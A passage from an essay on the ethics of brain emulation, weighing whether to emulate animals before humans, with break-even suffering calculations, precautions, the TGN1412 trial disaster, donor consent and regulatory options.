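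Birch also warns that an emulated animal brain could be sentient without showing impressive intelligence. *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog post about his book, reports that he began to see artificial sentience as a real issue when he learned about OpenWorm. Someone had loaded a version of its worm model into a Lego robot, which then behaved like a worm. He argues that regulation should address credible future risks as well as those from current technology. On this view, precautions for mouse emulations should be worked out while researchers are still working on worms and flies.

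A failed human emulation could be worse than a failed animal one, because a person can dread the future, grieve for a lost family and understand that they are a failed experiment. Metzinger calls this kind of suffering "high-level" and suggests that a self-conscious machine might suffer from knowing that its makers could have avoided creating it.

But he uses the term to describe what causes the suffering, not to claim that it hurts more. He thinks a system with fairly low intelligence could suffer intensely. You can also tell a person that the pain will stop in a minute, which a mouse can't understand, and a human donor might have agreed to the risk. So it's reasonable to give human failures more weight, but not to assume that animal failures hardly matter.

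### A break-even calculation

Suppose that the direct route produces D flawed human runs. A project that emulates animals first produces only A flawed human runs, but also N flawed animal runs. Let w be the weight of a flawed animal run compared with a flawed human one. The direct route then causes D units of suffering and the other project causes A + wN, so starting with animals causes less suffering if

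w < (D − A) / N

If D is 20, A is 5 and N is 300, the break-even weight is 15/300, or 0.05, so emulating animals first is better only if a flawed animal run counts for less than a twentieth of a flawed human one. These numbers are invented because nobody has data to estimate them. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Human failures, direct route | Human failures, animals first | Animal failures that count | Break-even weight |
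|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 5 | 300 | 0.05 |
| Tests on human tissue prevent most failures anyway | 8 | 5 | 300 | 0.01 |
| Animal emulations reveal few human faults | 20 | 17 | 300 | 0.01 |
| Builders search a mouse brain as thoroughly as Shiu and colleagues searched the fly's | 20 | 5 | 1,600 | 0.009 |
| Only 20 of the animal runs are mice, and the worms and flies feel nothing | 20 | 5 | 20 | 0.75 |
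| Success with animals makes builders overconfident | 20 | 22 | 300 | None; starting with animals is always worse |

The number of mouse runs matters a great deal. A project that finds most of its errors in worm emulations, and emulates a mouse only to confirm that the method works, has a much stronger case than one that uses emulated mice for routine debugging.

Counting neurons may be a poor way to choose w. Birch argues that brain size is a poor guide to whether an animal is sentient, and there's no obvious reason why the intensity of pain should be proportional to the number of neurons. A mouse has about 0.0008 as many neurons as a person, so under this method 300 flawed mice would count for only a quarter of one flawed human. If a mouse's agony matters as much as a person's, then 300 flawed mice are far worse than the 15 human failures they prevent.

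The starting example also assumes that every flawed run suffers. Suppose instead that 12 of the 20 human failures on the direct route would be too disordered to feel anything. If a mouse emulation helped builders prevent those 12 and three others, the remaining five might all suffer, and the animal emulations would have prevented only three cases of human suffering. If 180 of the 300 animal failures also felt nothing, the break-even weight would be 3/120, or 0.025, half the original figure.

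How long each emulation runs can change the answer even more. Metzinger suggests that researchers could begin to measure suffering by counting its smallest units, moments in which a system experiences something negative as its own, although he adds that intensity matters too. If each flawed mouse emulation runs for ten minutes and each flawed human emulation for a day, the animal runs total 50 hours and prevent 360 hours of human suffering. Starting with animals would then be worse only if an hour of a mouse's suffering counted for more than seven hours of a person's. If the mice run for a day and the humans for ten minutes, it would be worse if an hour of a mouse's suffering counted for more than about 0.0003 hours of a person's.

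The biggest effect could come after testing. Suppose the builders miss a subtle fault that causes suffering and make 10,000 copies of the emulation. If experience with animals made this one percentage point less likely, it would prevent 100 suffering human emulations on average. Adding these to the 15 in the starting example would raise the break-even weight from 0.05 to about 0.38.

But success with animals could also encourage more people to attempt human emulation, by making the cost easier to justify. Four projects with five failed human emulations each would produce as many failures as one project with 20.

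Some people would reject this kind of calculation. They might think it's wrong to create a person who will probably suffer, however many animals that spares, or that it's wrong to make any animal suffer for human purposes. They could still use the calculation to see who would be harmed on each route.

### Lowering the risk without animals

A team that skips animal emulations could try to run its failed human emulations for less time or make them less likely to suffer. Each precaution depends at least partly on the unvalidated model, some much more than others.

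Keeping runs short limits how long an emulation could suffer, even if everything in the model is wrong. Slow computers help too. At 65 to 119 times slower than real time, one simulated second takes a minute or two, which gives monitoring software plenty of time to react. A short run could reveal a seizure or badly abnormal firing rates, but not whether the emulation forms lasting memories or becomes unstable after a week.

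Short runs also add up. Ten thousand ten-second runs would amount to nearly 28 hours of experience. If the builders kept restarting the emulation from the same saved state, it might live through the same frightening ten seconds again and again. Philosophers may disagree about whether exact repeats count separately, but the builders would probably change something between runs, so most repeats wouldn't be exact.

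Builders could simulate an anaesthetic and reduce the dose gradually, checking at each stage that the emulation's activity resembles an anaesthetised person's. They could then find some faults before it woke up. However, propofol works mainly by strengthening the effect of inhibitory synapses, and the software that traced the human cortex sample missed 35% of those. An emulation missing that many would probably need a different dose, and some regions might stay active while others were suppressed.

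Ketamine would be especially risky because it blocks NMDA receptors, the type that patients with the encephalitis lose. At high doses it's an anaesthetic, but at lower doses it can cause hallucinations and feelings of detachment from the body. A team that misjudged the emulation's response could cause the kind of disturbance it was trying to prevent.

Another reason for caution is that surgical patients given a muscle relaxant occasionally wake during an operation and can't move or call for help. An emulation disconnected from its simulated body would be just as unable to do either. Builders could instead hold every neuron's voltage below its firing threshold, which would be much more reliable than a simulated drug, but a brain with no spikes can't provide much of a test.

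Builders could reduce the risk of suffering by running only some parts of a human emulation. The retina and spinal cord seem unlikely to be sentient alone, and the cerebellum may be a good candidate too. People with severe damage to the cerebellum, and even a few born almost entirely without one, are plainly conscious. Since it contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, builders could run most of the neurons in an emulation at what seems a fairly low risk. However, the cerebellum's circuits are unusually regular, so success there would be weak evidence that an emulation of the cortex would work.

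Birch's proposal about neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, is relevant to the remaining parts. He would treat an organoid as a sentience candidate if it had a working brain stem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. This suggests that builders should avoid connecting an emulated cortex to an emulated brain stem until late in testing. But he doesn't claim that tissue without a brain stem can't feel. Surgeons sometimes disconnect much of one hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, and we can't find out by asking whether the disconnected side still has experiences.

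Testing by parts also leaves the most dangerous step until last. When the builders first connect the emulated brain stem to the emulated cortex, they will be running a new system that might become conscious. If they skip animal emulations, the brain stem would be one of the least tested parts, because surgeons can't supply living slices of it.

**Removing pain.** Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. The same might be possible for human emulations. Pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant, is some medical precedent. However, an emulation without pain could still feel fear, nausea or suffocation. Removing pain also changes the brain that the builders are trying to validate. If they restored pain later, they would be running an untested version.

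A team could commit in advance to pausing the emulation if it had a seizure, if its activity moved outside the normal human range, or if it showed signs of distress. Seizures are the easiest to detect because researchers can calibrate a detector on recordings from patients. A distress detector is much less trustworthy because the fault that causes the suffering might also change the activity used to detect it.

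The team would need to keep the distress detector separate from the process of fixing the model. Otherwise, builders could adjust the model until the alarm stops without ending the distress, the same mistake they could make with an emulation's complaints. Birch describes a related "gaming problem", in which a system or its designer learns which signs people treat as evidence of sentience. The builders could guard against this by asking another group to keep some distress measures secret, but they still wouldn't know how many cases those measures missed.

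A stopping rule must also specify what happens to the emulation after it is stopped. The builders could delete it, keep it paused indefinitely or restart it after a repair. If Sandberg is right that a damaged emulation deserves the same protection as a patient, deletion may be wrong. A paused emulation presumably feels nothing, so pausing at least stops the harm while people decide. But if the repair failed, restarting would put the same person through another faulty run.

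Animal emulations could help test several of these precautions. Researchers could check whether a simulated anaesthetic affects an emulated mouse as the real drug affects real mice, and whether a seizure detector reacts in time. They could do some of these tests in very short runs with the emulated mouse's pain signals turned off, which would also reduce the harm to the mouse. Without an emulated mouse, the first complete test of the anaesthetic, the seizure detector and the stopping rule would be on an emulated person.

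## Consent and the rules for first trials in humans

Medicine has had rules about first experiments on people since the 1940s. No country seems to have written any for starting a human emulation, so the medical ones are the nearest guide. They favour testing on animals first, though less firmly than they once did.

*The Nuremberg Code* comes from the 1947 judgment of a US military tribunal against Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Under its third point, researchers should base a human experiment on animal results and knowledge of the disease, so that the expected results justify the experiment. Read literally, this rules out emulating a human brain without emulating animals first. But the purpose is to make sure researchers have good reasons before they put anyone at risk, and strong enough evidence from human tissue could also serve that purpose.

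The fifth point of the Nuremberg Code is a bigger obstacle because it forbids experiments when there is reason in advance to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," when the physicians are also the subjects. Most people expect the first human emulations to be damaged, so this point counts against any early attempt, even one that follows a successful mouse emulation. The exception might allow builders to emulate themselves.

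The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) is the main international statement of research ethics for doctors. Its 2024 version requires "adequate laboratory and, as appropriate, animal experimentation" before research on people. A team that skipped animals could argue that mouse emulations aren't appropriate because human neurons differ from mouse neurons. An ethics committee would probably ask why the team hadn't at least tested its preservation, tracing and software on a mouse, since those differences matter less for such tests.

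Neither document clearly protects an emulation. The Declaration of Helsinki covers research on people and on "identifiable human material or data", and a scan of a donor's whole brain is highly identifiable. But it doesn't say whether a running emulation is a participant. US federal research rules define a human subject as a living individual, which excludes a dead donor and possibly the emulation.

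### The US retreat from mandatory animal tests

For decades, US law allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to ask for "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before a human trial. In December 2022, the *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* replaced that phrase with "nonclinical tests", which covers experiments on cells and tissue, computer models and chemical tests as well as animal tests. FDA Law Blog's *Separating the Hype from the Hyperbole Surrounding FDORA's Alternatives to Animal Testing* points out that the change encourages alternatives without ending animal testing.

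The FDA went further in April 2025 with its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of immune proteins. Developing one typically uses 144 monkeys or other primates, which cost up to $50,000 each. The alternatives to animal testing include slices of donated human organs, which resemble the brain slices a direct-route team would use.

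The roadmap states that over 90% of drugs that look safe and effective in animals never receive approval. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of those drugs failed because they didn't work, not because they hurt anyone, and the figure leaves out every drug that animal tests stopped.

The legal change is unfinished. On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company needs. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, serious objections would force the agency to withdraw the rule, and it can't take effect before 4 February 2027, according to *FDA Wants to Drop "Animal" from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026), an article by the campaign group Rise for Animals. The U.S. Congress's *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would order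 the FDA to make the change within a year. The Senate passed one version in December 2025 and the House another in July 2026, but by late September they hadn't agreed on a single text.

Rise for Animals also complains of a double standard, in which regulators presume that animal tests are appropriate but require evidence that the alternatives work. A defender of going straight to human emulation could make the same objection to the emulation roadmaps, since nobody has shown that success with a mouse emulation predicts success with a human one.

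### Six volunteers at Northwick Park

The FDA's roadmap mentions TGN1412, an antibody that looked safe in monkeys but nearly killed people. The company TeGenero hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. TGN1412 attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. T cells normally need a signal through another receptor before they respond strongly, but TGN1412 could activate them almost without that signal.

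In animals, the drug mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which calm immune responses, and researchers detected no toxic effects. Rhesus and cynomolgus monkeys also received it without obvious severe harm.

The first human trial of the drug took place on 13 March 2006 in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) later treated the men in intensive care and describe what happened to them in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Eight healthy volunteers received infusions ten minutes apart. Six got the drug, at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and two got salt water.

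All six treated men had back pain within 95 minutes, and five had severe headaches. Vomiting or diarrhoea, fevers of about 40 °C and falling blood pressure followed. Their immune cells were releasing huge amounts of cytokines, proteins that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours the men were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal clotting. All six needed dialysis, and two needed ventilators. One spent 21 days in intensive care. They all survived, though *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, reports that some were permanently injured.

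The dosing schedule made the disaster worse. The eighth infusion came about 70 minutes after the first, but no headache began until at least 50 minutes after a dose, so most of the men had been dosed before anyone could have felt ill. If the staff had waited two hours between volunteers and stopped at the first reaction, five of the six men who received the drug would not have been given it. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that the official inquiry, led by Gordon Duff, recommended treating volunteers one at a time, with a period of observation after each.

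### Why the monkeys gave no warning

Regulators ruled out contamination. Researchers then suspected that monkey CD28 differed slightly from human CD28, so the drug attached to it less well. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* tested this by sequencing the gene in 25 monkeys. The part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human version, and the drug attached about equally well to monkey and human T cells. But the monkey cells didn't produce the calcium signal that T cells give when activated.

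A likely explanation came in 2010, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. After an infection, some T cells stay in the tissues as effector memory cells, ready to release inflammatory proteins if the infection returns. In people, these cells carry a receptor called CD28. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* attributes the missed warning to the lack of CD28 on the monkeys' effector memory cells. *Living in LALA land* adds that the antibody's other end also has to attach to receptors, and that researchers seem to have underestimated how much this mattered. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that working out the science took six years.

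Tests on human cells could also mislead. Outsourcing-Pharma reports that TGN1412 caused neither a large release of cytokines nor rapid cell division in blood tests. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes a later test in which a team fixed the antibody in place before exposing human white blood cells to it. The cells released large amounts of cytokines and multiplied rapidly. Developers can now use tests like this to screen new antibodies before giving them to people.

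The case gives the direct route some support, because two species of monkey were a poor guide to people even though their receptor was identical to the human one. Similarly, nine mammal species followed an ion-channel rule that human neurons break. But tests on human blood also missed the danger, and tests on a slice of human brain tissue could likewise miss a fault that appears only in a living brain. One disaster also doesn't show how often animal tests work, because few people hear about the drugs that monkey tests kept out of human trials.

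### Where the comparison with a drug breaks down

A drug goes into a body that already works, so the volunteer is fine if the drug does nothing. An emulation has no healthy state to fall back on, so an error in the model is an error in the person's brain. Doctors can also start a drug trial with a tiny fraction of the dose they expect to use. Emulation has no exact equivalent, and the closest substitutes are very short runs and runs of single parts, such as the cerebellum.

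The case against animal drug tests doesn't fully apply to animal emulations, partly because the animals serve a different purpose. Drug companies use a monkey as a stand-in for a human body. Emulation builders would use a mouse emulation partly to test their method, which might work for people even where the mouse's details don't carry over.

Running an emulation is safer than a drug trial in one respect, because the builders can pause it immediately. The doctors at Northwick Park couldn't remove the antibody, so they could only treat its effects and wait.

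### What a donor can agree to

Donors might allow researchers to preserve and scan their brains but not to run the resulting emulation. They might accept one run but refuse further runs after a repair. A consent form would need a separate question for each of these.

If the donor is already dead, the scan resembles any other use of a body left to science. Scanning a living volunteer is much harder to justify. Sandberg, in his paper on the ethics of brain emulation, compares such a scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance that anyone wakes up afterwards.

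Under the Nuremberg Code, subjects should know an experiment's duration and its foreseeable hazards. The first donor could know very little about either. That doesn't make consent worthless, since the men in the Northwick Park drug trial also accepted unknown risks. But animal emulations would give later donors some evidence about the hazards, such as how many of the last ten emulated mice had seizures.

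The men at Northwick Park also took the risk themselves. A donor does so only if the emulation is the same person, which nobody knows how to establish. If it is, waking up damaged is like waking up disabled after agreeing to risky brain surgery, but if it isn't, the donor has agreed to an experiment on somebody else.

Doctors face a milder version of this problem with advance directives, in which people say how they want to be treated if they develop dementia. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow such a directive even if the patient later seems content and wants something different. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient's present interests should count, since the person who signed may have cared about different things. Dworkin's argument depends on the patient no longer being able to make such decisions, but an emulation might still reason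 well while in pain or missing ten years of memories. So on either view, the donor's earlier consent is a poor reason to continue if the emulation asks the builders to stop.

Builders might argue that nobody consents to being born, and that parents do nothing wrong by having a child who will probably have a good life. This is a reasonable defence of emulation once it works reliably, but a weak one for the first attempts, which are the least likely to lead to a good life.

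The builders could not shift responsibility to the donor. The World Medical Association says that researchers are always responsible for protecting participants, even those who have consented.

### When an emulation wants to stop

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, people can leave a study at any time without reprisal. A volunteer who leaves a drug trial can go home, but an emulation that leaves still needs its builders' computers to run. It might want to end the tests and keep running, be paused, or be deleted. In case it wants to keep running, the builders would have to set aside money for the computers before the first run. The Declaration similarly expects sponsors to arrange treatment in advance for participants who still need it after a trial.

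Saved copies of an emulation create a consent problem that medical trials don't have. If an emulation refused to continue, the builders could load a version saved an hour earlier and ask again in different words, repeating this until a copy agreed. The right to withdraw would offer little protection unless a refusal also applied to copies restarted from earlier states.

Some emulations would be unable to refuse because a fault had left them silent or confused. For people who can't consent, the Declaration requires permission from a legal representative. The research must also be likely to benefit them personally or involve only minimal risk and burden. A first run carries more than minimal risk, so it could qualify only if being brought into existence counts as a benefit, which is doubtful when the likely result is a damaged mind. A later repair has a stronger case for qualifying, since it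 might relieve existing suffering.

The choice of representative also matters, because relatives may badly want the person back and the builders want a result. Under the Declaration, someone independent should seek consent when a participant depends on the researcher, and an emulation depends on its builders completely. Researchers should also, under the Declaration, respect dissent from people who can't legally consent. A confused emulation that keeps trying to pull away from its simulated room is probably expressing dissent, even if the donor consented in writing.

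### What tissue donors have agreed to

Patients who have brain tissue removed in surgery are usually asked to consent to its use in research. That consent is probably enough for the slice tests, because a model of a cubic millimetre of cortex is very unlikely to feel anything.

The Declaration of Helsinki calls for consent to the "foreseeable" later uses of a sample. Most people who leave their brains to a brain bank expect research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and few can have foreseen that someone might run an emulation of their brain. Where researchers can't realistically get new consent, the Declaration lets an ethics committee decide. That makes sense for blood samples and medical records, but a committee's approval seems a weak justification for running an emulation of a donor's brain.

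People who arrange to have their brains preserved in the hope of revival have agreed to much more, but they haven't necessarily volunteered to be the first test. Some might prefer to wait until the method had worked on a hundred other people, and a good consent form would let them say so.

### A rule that stops at the mouse

A country could ban emulations of mice and other vertebrates but leave out humans by accident, though no one seems to have proposed doing so deliberately. Britain's main law on animal experiments protects living vertebrates "other than man" because separate rules cover research on people. If Parliament extended that law to emulated animals in the same words, it would exclude emulated humans, and the rules for human research might not cover them either.

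A ban like this could push builders towards the direct route. The break-even calculation used an invented example in which a team that goes straight to a human produces 20 flawed human emulations, while a team that starts with animals produces five. Now suppose that a fraction s of the teams aiming at a human emulation respond to the ban by skipping the mouse, and the rest give up. The average number of flawed human emulations per team becomes 20s, compared with five if there were no ban. The ban therefore makes things worse for emulated humans if

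20s > 5, or s > 0.25

In this example, the ban backfires if more than a quarter of the teams skip straight to human emulation. Even then, it might reduce total suffering by preventing the mouse failures. Nobody knows what the real fraction would be. A team that wants mouse emulations for drug research has no reason to switch to humans, but a team whose investors expect a human emulation may have little to lose by switching. Requiring heavy paperwork for emulated mice and none for emulated people would create a weaker form of the same incentive. The simplest fix is to apply any limit on animal emulations to human ones as well.

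### Three ways to write the rule

Lawmakers who wanted to cover human emulations could ban them along with animal ones, require success with an animal first, or require specified evidence from human tissue.

| Design | Who has proposed it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban both animal and human emulations that might be conscious | Metzinger's moratorium would have this effect until 2050 | Human-tissue work continues, so builders may be ready for a human before they have emulated an animal |
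| Require a working animal emulation first | Apparently nobody, as a law; Sandberg and Bostrom expected this order | Animals may suffer, and success can miss faults specific to humans |
| Require stated evidence from human tissue | Apparently nobody, for emulation | Nobody knows what score would be good enough |

A rule that requires a successful animal emulation first would have to name the animal and define success. Success with a worm would reveal little about mammalian brains. If the rule required a macaque, builders would have to risk harming emulated animals much more like us. Normal behaviour would not be enough to count as success, because builders can tune an emulation to produce it.

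The FDA's work on alternatives to animal tests could be a model for a rule about human tissue. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (2026) summarises the agency's March 2026 draft guidance. Developers must state what they will use a method for, show that it is relevant to human biology, describe it technically and show that it suits its purpose. An equivalent rule for emulation could require blind predictions about scanned slices, with a minimum number of tests for each group of cell types and an outside laboratory to score them. It would need a separate requirement for the brain stem, which surgeons can't sample. It could also borrow from the Duff inquiry by allowing only one new emulation at a time, with a long observation period before the next.

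Birch has made a more flexible proposal than any of these, though not specifically for brain emulation. Companies would need a licence for work that risks creating artificial sentience, and would have to follow a code of good practice. A licensing body could ask for animal results, tissue results or both, and change its requirements as evidence came in.

Any regulator who relied on human tissue would still have to choose a pass mark. The FDA has ways to do this for drugs. One chip lined with human liver cells flagged 87% of a set of drugs that damage the liver, a score researchers could calculate because patients had already taken those drugs. The roadmap also asks companies to submit results from new methods alongside animal data, so that the agency can judge the methods. Before the first human emulation, there will be no human outcomes for comparison. Builders could instead score a model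 against mouse brain slices, then run the whole mouse emulation to see whether a good score predicted a healthy emulated animal. Unless they do this in at least one species, regulators will have to guess the pass mark for a human emulation.
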